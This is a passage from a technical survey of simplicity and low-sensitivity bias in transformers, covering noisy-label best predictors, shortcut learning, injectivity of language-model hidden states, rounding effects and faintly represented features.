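The fraction is the correlation between the vote totals of two noisy strings that differ in one bit. At that bit, each original string matches one of the two noisy strings, so its weight has a factor of 1 − p in that string's vote and a factor of p in the other's. The other bits contribute the same factors to both votes. For long strings the totals are approximately Gaussian, and two Gaussian variables with correlation r have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π.

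At a flip rate of 0.1, the correlation is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. Its arccosine is 1.35, and dividing by π gives 0.43.

| Flip rate | Correlation between neighbouring votes | Average sensitivity of the best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50n |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.43n |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.34n |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.24n |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.13n |

The random function has an average sensitivity of about 0.5n at every flip rate, so at a flip rate of 0.3 the best predictor is about half as sensitive as the function that produced the labels.

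This holds on average, but not for every function. Peters and colleagues found a function on six bits whose best predictor, at a flip rate of 0.4, is more sensitive than the function itself. Such cases seem to be rare. The researchers found none among functions on up to four bits, or among several million random functions on five to eight bits.

### Why PARITY and odd-length MAJORITY are exceptions

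Weinberger and Shayevitz proved in 2018 that the best way to predict PARITY, or MAJORITY on an odd number of bits, from a noisy input string is to apply the same function to that string. Noise changes a parity only if it flips an odd number of the relevant bits. When the flip rate is below one half, an even number of flips is more likely, so the parity of the noisy string is the best guess. For four relevant bits and a flip rate of 0.1, that guess is right 70 per cent of the time.

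MAJORITY on an odd number of bits treats ones and zeros symmetrically and has no ties, so if ones are ahead in the noisy string, they were probably ahead in the original. With an even number of bits, ties are possible, and Peters and colleagues count them as yes. The four-bit function therefore outputs yes on 11 of the 16 strings. At a flip rate of 0.32, the best predictor outputs no only when all four noisy bits are zero. This predictor has an average sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true function.

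Small transformers did well on the exceptions. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each flip rate, with 2,000 noisy examples per training set, on the majority of five bits in strings of 20 or 40 and of three bits in strings of 50. Even at modest flip rates, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the highest possible accuracy. Some transformers also learned the clean parity function of four bits in strings of 20 from 5,000 noisy examples, but almost no LSTM did. The transformers' advantage nearly disappeared on the majority of four bits, where the best predictor differs from the true function.

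Researchers who test noise only on parities and odd-length majorities can therefore overestimate how well transformers recover a function from noisy inputs.

### Random functions and a trap

To test more typical cases, Peters and colleagues drew 3,200 random functions of ten-bit strings, each depending on five, six or seven of the bits. They used 5,000 training examples and flip rates of up to 0.3. The transformers came close to the lowest possible error on noisy strings and overfitted little. But they learned the true function only when it was nearly as good as the best predictor on noisy strings and had nearly the same sensitivity. The more the true function's sensitivity exceeded the best predictor's, the worse the transformers generally did on clean strings.

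This result alone does not show that the simplicity bias was harmful. Any learner that minimises its error on noisy strings will learn the best predictor rather than the true function, whether or not it is biased towards low sensitivity. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in error grows with the gap in sensitivity, which makes it hard to separate the two causes.

They therefore looked for a function whose best predictor is less sensitive but hardly more accurate on noisy strings. Their "trap" function depends on eight bits of a 14-bit string and returns yes when exactly three or four of them are ones. The flip rate is 0.2. The probability of a yes for each noisy string can be calculated from this definition.

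| Ones among the eight noisy bits | Chance that the true answer is yes | True function on a clean string with this many ones | Best prediction from the noisy string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 19% or 34% | No | No |
| 2 | 52% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 64% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 42% | No | No |
| 6 to 8 | 24% or less | No | No |

The two functions differ only on strings with two ones. On noisy strings, the true function is right 62.0 per cent of the time and the best predictor 62.4 per cent. On clean strings, the best predictor is right only 89 per cent of the time. The best predictor's average sensitivity is 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the true function. This difference is smaller than the paper suggests by calling it very large.

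About 1,100 of the 10,000 training strings have two ones among the relevant bits. In these strings, the yes labels should outnumber the no labels by about 39, but chance alone typically shifts this difference by about 33. The data therefore barely distinguish the two functions, so a learner's bias can determine which one it learns. The transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training set.

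Peters and colleagues then reversed the preference by changing the loss to

loss − λ · as(f),

where f is the network's current function and λ sets the strength of the extra term. Training minimises the loss, so subtracting sensitivity rewards it. With λ near 1, transformers came much closer to the true function. In the abstract, the researchers describe the term as a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, which is the reverse of what this formula does. A penalty of that kind would push the network further into the trap, since the true function is the more sensitive of the two.

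The escape is the paper's best evidence that the bias itself can do harm, because it changes the preference without changing the architecture or the data. But it worked only for a narrow range of λ, and the researchers tested it on only one trap function. It did not work for the majority of four bits at a flip rate of 0.32. In that case the data themselves favour the wrong function, since the best predictor is about 2.2 percentage points more accurate on noisy strings than the correct function, compared with 0.4 for the trap.

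Natural data may rarely meet the conditions for this kind of failure. At a flip rate of p, the best predictor is always the true function if the chance that noise leaves all k relevant bits unchanged, (1 − p)ᵏ, is above one half. This condition holds for flip rates of up to 13 per cent for five bits and 9 per cent for seven. In their experiments, Peters and colleagues found that the two functions usually coincided below a rate of about 10 per cent. But the threshold falls as k grows, and for 100 bits it is 0.7 per cent.

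The analysis also assumes that bits flip independently. The result should not change much if some bits flip more often than others, according to Peters and colleagues, but correlated flips can make the best predictor more sensitive than the true function. They suggest that errors in training text could make it harder for large language models to learn arithmetic and other sensitive tasks. They did not test any language models, and errors in text are neither independent nor uniformly random.

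### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that predicts the labels in the training data but that the designer doesn't want the network to use. If shortcuts tend to be simple, a simplicity bias will favour them even when the data contain no errors.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. In one, each example has 50 features. One feature is linear, with positive values for one label and negative values for the other. The other 49 have values in five separate bands that alternate between the labels, so a classifier needs four thresholds to use one of them. They trained networks on all 50 features. Shuffling the linear feature between test examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together had no effect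 on their predictions.

The networks learned the complex features perfectly when Shah and colleagues removed the linear one. Shah and colleagues also trained four convolutional networks on images that placed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. All four used only the digit, although GoogLeNet could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

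Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more reliable. In another dataset, the linear feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95 per cent, while each of the complex features was still perfect. Fully connected networks reached only 94 to 95 per cent on test data because they relied on the linear feature alone. Their training accuracy was between 98 and 99.9 per cent, so they had memorised most of the exceptions instead of using a complex feature that would have classified them correctly. The bias therefore reduced accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Neither training several networks and combining their predictions nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem.

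*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined such features and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Neither study shows that transformers behave the same way. Shah and colleagues ran their main experiments on fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

Their notion of simplicity also differs from low sensitivity. They count the linear pieces in the boundary between the labels. A classifier that took a vote among all 50 features would need many more pieces, but changing any single feature would never change its answer. The trained networks' answer changes about half the time when one replaces the linear feature, so they learned the function that is more sensitive to changes in a single feature. A bias towards low sensitivity would favour the vote, just as the attention model of Vasudeva and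 colleagues relied on a majority of frequent tokens when that was harder to overturn than a single decisive token. The 50-feature study is good evidence that simplicity biases can do harm, but weak evidence that a bias towards low sensitivity does.

### Shortcuts in transformers and language models

Transformers take shortcuts in language tasks. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues, which found that BERT, a pretrained transformer, relied on word overlap and similar surface patterns when judging whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", even though the two sentences contain the same words. Word overlap predicts the correct label well if such pairs are rare in the training data.

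*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* applies the same idea to training language models. A model can often predict the next token from a familiar phrase or the topic of a passage. Once it does, the loss on that example drops, leaving little pressure to learn anything deeper. The paper therefore treats examples whose loss falls steadily or is already low as easy, and repeats or rephrases the others more often. However, an example can also be hard because its label or text is wrong. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, the examples that transformers did not fit were the mislabelled ones, and repeating those would have encouraged memorisation.

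The amount of data may affect how long a network relies on a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest message that describes both a model and the labels it fails to predict. A complex feature makes the description of the model longer, so it is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the labels by more.

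Suppose a shortcut predicts 90 per cent of labels, a complex feature predicts them all, and the complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the total description is shorter with the complex feature once there are more than about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is 98 per cent accurate, the corrections take only about 0.14 bits per example, and the complex feature needs more than about 7,100 examples to give the shorter description.

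More data should therefore help a network to abandon a shortcut. Marty and colleagues predict that it can also do harm, because a large dataset may justify learning a complex cue that is unreliable outside the training environment. In that case, limiting the data acts as regularisation.

This account describes the solution an ideal compressor would choose, which a real network may not find. Paren's small transformers often missed a strong feature hidden among weak ones, even when trained on new examples at every step. The description length also depends on how one measures complexity, so the theory does not by itself predict which features transformers specifically will neglect.

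### The condition both sides accept

Paren's condition is that the bias helps if the desired function is the simplest one that minimises the training loss, and can do harm if the data also allow a simpler shortcut. With label noise the condition has to be slightly looser, because the true function fits only about 90 per cent of the labels and a network can lower its loss by memorising the rest. The looser condition depends on how much extra complexity a better fit requires. Fitting 3,000 arbitrary errors requires a separate exception for each. In the trap, the true function is more sensitive than the shortcut and fits the noisy data no better.

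Whether the bias helps also depends on the inputs the model will be used on. The function that best predicts noisy strings is the right one to learn if later strings will be equally noisy, but not if they will be clean. The bias therefore helps when the target is the simplest function that fits the data well, and harms when a simpler function fits nearly as well but gives different answers on the inputs the model will be used on.

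## Whether ignored input differences are erased or only faint

When a transformer gives two inputs the same answer, it may have erased the difference between them, ignored it, or represented it only faintly. The difference is erased if both inputs produce the same internal state, which is the vector the network computes at a position in the text and uses for its prediction. It is ignored if the states differ but the answer stays the same. It is faint if it accounts for little of the variation among states, though the answer may still depend on it. In theory, language models erase differences with probability zero. Rounding on real computers can erase them, but experiments suggest that most overlooked differences are ignored or faint.

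### Why different prompts have different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers are injective with probability one, meaning that no two prompts lead to the same state at the last token. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, which use causal attention. The result covers all prompts up to a fixed maximum length and holds both when the parameters are random and after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

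Suppose a much simpler network represents the tokens 0 and 1 by the numbers a and b, and its state is the average of these numbers over the string. The string 001 gives (2a + b)/3 and 011 gives (a + 2b)/3, which are equal only if a = b. The points with a = b form a line in the plane. A line has no area, so randomly drawn values of a and b fall on it with probability zero.

In a real transformer, the squared distance between the states of two prompts is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so finding one parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough to show that almost all settings do. If the prompts differ in the last token, a network that passes that token's vector straight through separates them. If they differ only earlier, an attention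 head can separate them by putting almost all its weight on the first position where they differ. Because the number of prompts is finite, the settings that give any two prompts the same state together have no volume.

This argument holds only if the model has information about position. The plain average above is the same for 001 and 010, whatever a and b are. Rotary position embeddings are not always enough to fix this, because they affect only the attention weights. Without a start-of-text token, a model that relied on them alone would end up in the same state after three copies of a token as after four, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector.

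Training could still create collisions if gradient descent moved a whole region of parameter space onto the collision set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient step can stretch and bend such a region but cannot flatten it. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to Adam, a common optimiser for language models, but not to clipped gradients or low-precision updates, which are also common in practice.

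### Different states can be very close

Injectivity sets no minimum distance between states, so it is compatible with low sensitivity. Write bits as +1 and −1, and suppose a network's state is the single number

h(x) = x₁ + 0.001 · (x₂/2 + x₃/4 + … + xₙ/2ⁿ⁻¹).

Every string has its own value of h, because the bits after the first act as the digits of a binary number. The state therefore records all n bits. But the sign of h always equals x₁, so a network that outputs the sign computes FIRST and ignores the other bits. Flipping the 20th bit, for example, changes h by about 0.000000004 and never changes the output.

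Injectivity is also compatible with the theorem that a transformer with bounded parameters and ε above zero gives the same answer to all sufficiently long strings. That theorem concerns answers with a fixed margin between yes and no, and the states behind the same answer can still differ. The injectivity proof also assumes ε is above zero, so one network can satisfy both results.

### Searching for collisions

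To see how far apart states are in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code through six language models, which gave about five billion pairs of prompts to compare. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions in any layer. The table shows the smallest distance in four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
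|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |

Von Strauss found in Llama and Qwen models that the state vectors get longer from layer to layer, and that the distances between them stay roughly constant relative to that length. The growth of these distances with depth therefore does not mean that later layers separate prompts better.

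In a more demanding test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, this produced about 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

Neither test targets a change to one early token in a long prompt, which is the case that matters most for low sensitivity. Two randomly drawn prompts differ at almost every position. In the extended prompts, only the last token varies, and the residual connection carries it into the final state undiluted.

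Von Strauss tried to measure how far a state moves per changed token by dividing the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. For the pairs with the lowest values, this figure fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. But the pairs were random, so longer prompts also differed at more positions, which lowers the figure even if the distance stays the same. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a single edit.

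### Recovering text from states

If every prompt has its own state, the prompt should in principle be recoverable from that state. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed and searches for each later token in the same way. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, it needs at most T × V trials, and it uses gradients to try likely tokens first.

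SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered 10-token prompts perfectly from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights stored in four bits.

SipIt recovers each token from the state at that token's own position, where the token's effect is strongest, so its success does not show that the last state keeps early tokens in a usable form. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work.

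Badger (2026) attempted this harder task in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* by training a second network to reconstruct a passage from the state at its last token. The table shows the percentage of tokens the second network recovered from three pretrained models.

| Passage length in tokens | BERT large | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
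| 16 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.7 |
| 64 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| 256 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 512 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

The results for 512 tokens are barely better than for a small transformer with random parameters, from which the decoder recovered 4.7 per cent. Lack of space in the vector isn't the main reason, because when Badger trained small transformers to store a passage instead of predicting the next token, a decoder recovered 33.5 per cent of 512-token passages, and transformers trained on 256-token passages reached 95 per cent. Badger's explanation is that predicting one token usually requires only a few earlier ones, so training does little to make the model keep the rest in an accessible form.

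Badger agrees that states are almost certainly unique on any finite dataset. The failure of Badger's decoder does not prove erasure, because a larger decoder or longer training might recover more. But the failure does weaken the practical meaning of Nikolaou and colleagues' description of language models as "lossless", because another network that reads only the final state faces the same problem.

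### What rounding removes

The injectivity theorems assume exact real numbers, but language models usually store their states in 16 bits. A common format is bfloat16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) confirms that the next number above 1 in this format is 1 + 1/128, and that adding 1/256 to 1 gives 1.

Suppose one entry of a state is 1, and changing a single token among n would add 1/n to it, as uniform averaging suggests.

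| n | Exact result | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0100 | 1.0078 |
| 255 | 1.0039 | 1.0078 |
| 256 | 1.0039 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0010 | 1 |

From 256 tokens onwards, the change disappears from this entry. The threshold depends on the entry's size, because the steps between representable numbers grow with the numbers. If the entry were 4, the change would disappear from 64 tokens onwards.

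The loss usually happens when the computer stores a result rather than during the calculation. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that most of the main operations compute internally in 32 bits and then reduce their results to 16 bits. Attention is a partial exception because its arithmetic introduces a larger error.

A real state has thousands of entries, and two states become identical only if every entry rounds to the same value in both. Most entries start between the numbers that bfloat16 can represent. If their positions between those numbers are random, a change of 0.0001 pushes about 1.3 per cent of entries near 1 across a rounding boundary. In a state with 4,096 such entries, about 52 would then differ by a full step of 1/128. Rounding therefore tends to leave a small difference in a few entries instead of removing it.

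This helps explain why von Strauss found no exact collisions among sampled prompts in bfloat16. Rounding the stored states to 8 bits produced none either, but rounding them to 4 bits, which leaves only about 16 possible values per entry, produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss also proves that prompts keep separate states if no state moves by more than half the smallest distance between any two states.

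That guarantee may not hold in ordinary use. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama-1.1B in two 16-bit formats and measured the distance between the resulting states. The distance grew from 0.002 before the first layer to 0.92 after the last, similar to the smallest distances between prompts in larger models. The theorem cannot exclude collisions when errors are this large, although such errors do not imply that collisions occur.

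Some prompts must collide in 16 bits because there are more possible prompts than states. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, each with at most 65,536 possible values, so there are at most 2^65,536 states. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts of 3,900 tokens already outnumber these states, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so this does not prove that any two ordinary texts collide. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) proves that specially constructed networks can be injective in floating-point arithmetic if their layers are wide enough, but the proof does not cover trained networks.

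### Long runs of the same token

The clearest practical case of near-erasure involves repeated tokens. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that the last token's final representations in the two sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, if positional information fades with distance. They call this representational collapse.

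Adding another copy of a repeated token has even less effect than changing a token. Suppose a prompt contains 300 ones and ten other tokens, and attention is uniform. One more 1 raises the share of ones from 300/310 to 301/311, a difference of about 0.0001. Replacing a 1 with a 0 changes the share by 1/310, about 30 times as much.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a string. For strings of only ones, at a length of around 50, the final states for n and n + 1 ones were about as close as machine precision allows. With random digits before the final ones, the states also drew closer as the string grew, but more slowly. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

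These measurements concern the state at a single position. The states at earlier positions still record their own tokens, and the model can attend to them again when it generates the next token. So when two inputs produce nearly the same state at one position, a one-step answer that depends on their difference is unreliable, but the model as a whole still retains that difference.

### A few tokens with most of the influence

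Another way to study ignored differences is to measure how much each token affects the output. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* does this for GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on 256-token inputs. It estimates a token's influence from the gradient of the output with respect to that token's input vector, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the vector.

Between 5 and 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. Ten is the maximum possible, because the shares add up to one. Even in the cases with only five such tokens, those five made up 2 per cent of the input and had at least half of the influence. The first and last tokens consistently had the most. Many tokens had almost no influence, but none had zero.

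The last token has a direct route to the output through the residual connection. The first token may matter for a reason unrelated to its meaning, since many attention heads place much of their weight on the first position whatever token is there. Barbero and colleagues point out that causal attention also gives early tokens more routes to the final state. With five tokens and three layers, information can travel to the last position by 15 routes from the first token but by only one from the last token. A token's influence also depends on the attention weights along each route, so more routes do not guarantee more influence.

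Gradients describe tiny changes and can be a poor guide to what a model relies on. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, identified the 128 directions in a middle-layer state with the strongest loss gradient. Removing the part of the state along these directions changed Mistral-7B's next-token probabilities by only 0.06 nats. Keeping only that part changed them by 5 to 10 nats in Mistral-7B and two larger models. Mistral-7B's output was therefore sensitive to small changes along these directions, even though it depended little on the part of the state that lay along them.

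Bell estimated the directions from only 200 samples in these models, and the estimates varied with the choice of samples. GPT-2 models showed the opposite pattern. Still, the result is a reason not to read the influence figures as a list of the words a model uses. A gradient measures the effect of a much smaller change than replacing a whole word.

### Features that a network uses but represents faintly

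Faint differences can still be important. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute two features of the same input, each with a separate output. In the basic experiment, a four-layer fully connected network received 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The network learned to compute both perfectly, even on new inputs.

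The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiments, reports more than 50 per cent for the easy feature and about 5 per cent for the hard one. Since each feature is 0 as often as it is 1, changing the easy one moves the average hidden state about three times as far as changing the hard one. The hard feature is also the more sensitive function of the input.

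The network still uses the hard feature, even though it is faint. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the states along the direction for the hard feature, they could reverse every answer about it without affecting the answers about the easy one. This took a smaller movement than reversing the easy answers did, so a small difference in the state can have a large effect on the output.

Learning order explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance explained by that feature kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

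The rest seems to come from the many ways a network can represent a complex feature. For example, it can compute the parity of two bits as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these produce different intermediate values. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant bits instead of by their parity alone. This left a large gap when the network had learned both features together, but the gap disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first.

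The variance a feature explains also depends on how often it occurs. In another experiment, features present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that is present in a share p of inputs and shifts the state by a distance D contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. If both features shift the state equally far, the common one contributes 0.25D² and the rare one 0.09D².

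Small transformers showed similar patterns, with exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues trained encoder-decoder transformers to report whether parts of a letter sequence matched a pattern. Near the output, features explained more variance if they were simpler or if the model reported them earlier. In the encoder, features that involved more tokens were stronger. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. The preference for simple features therefore depends on the architecture, the layer and the task.

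### What this means for interpreting networks

Principal component analysis, a common way to simplify a network's states, finds the directions in which they vary most, so it can miss a faint feature that the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of the states in their basic experiment, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

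Methods that compare two networks can fail in the same way. In some cases, networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features. The researchers expect a related problem with sparse autoencoders, which break states into simpler parts, because their training rewards reconstructing the largest variations.

One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word, because the differences in variance reflect real differences in computation. Lampinen and colleagues accept much of this in their 2025 paper. Computing a parity does require different intermediate steps from reading one bit, and the strength of a feature determines how large a disturbance the network can tolerate before its answer changes. They reply that an analyst who treats variance as a measure of importance will still reach the wrong conclusion about what the network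 computes.

Features that a network represents only faintly can be ignored by classifiers trained on its states. The 2024 study trained new classifiers on the states of a finished network, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. So even if a network has learned a complex feature, any system built on it can still favor simpler ones.

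### Overlooked differences in text

A model's answers alone cannot show whether it has erased a difference or ignored it. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a language model from 2024, for the last digit of a long run of ones followed by a single 0. The model began to answer 1 incorrectly when the sequence was about 300 digits long. It did much better when the 0 came first and the prompt asked for the first digit. It also did better when the ones and zeros alternated, or when the prompt hinted that the answer was not necessarily a 1.

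If the hint led the model to detect the 0, its states must still have recorded that digit, so the difference was ignored rather than erased. But the correct answer was always 0, so the hint may only have made the model less likely to answer 1. Testing the same hint on strings that end in 1 would distinguish the two explanations. The failure to tell n ones from n + 1 is closer to erasure, because measurements in Gemma 7B show that the final states for the two inputs are nearly identical.

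Word order is a more natural example. BERT relies on word overlap when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so it seems to ignore word order, although McCoy and colleagues' result concerns only the model's judgements and not its internal states. BERT adds position vectors to its tokens, so two sentences with the same words in a different order enter the network as different inputs. However, the injectivity theorem for decoder-only models does not cover BERT, because its attention is not causal.

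Experiments on small transformers make erasure less likely as a general explanation for such errors. Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to identify the structure of artificial English sentences with complex grammar, along with the nouns in particular roles. Sentence structure was the strongest feature in the encoder, and the nouns' roles were among the strongest near the output. Transformers can therefore represent word order strongly when the training task depends on it. Because the shortcut usually worked in training, training put little pressure on BERT to use word order, even if its states recorded it.
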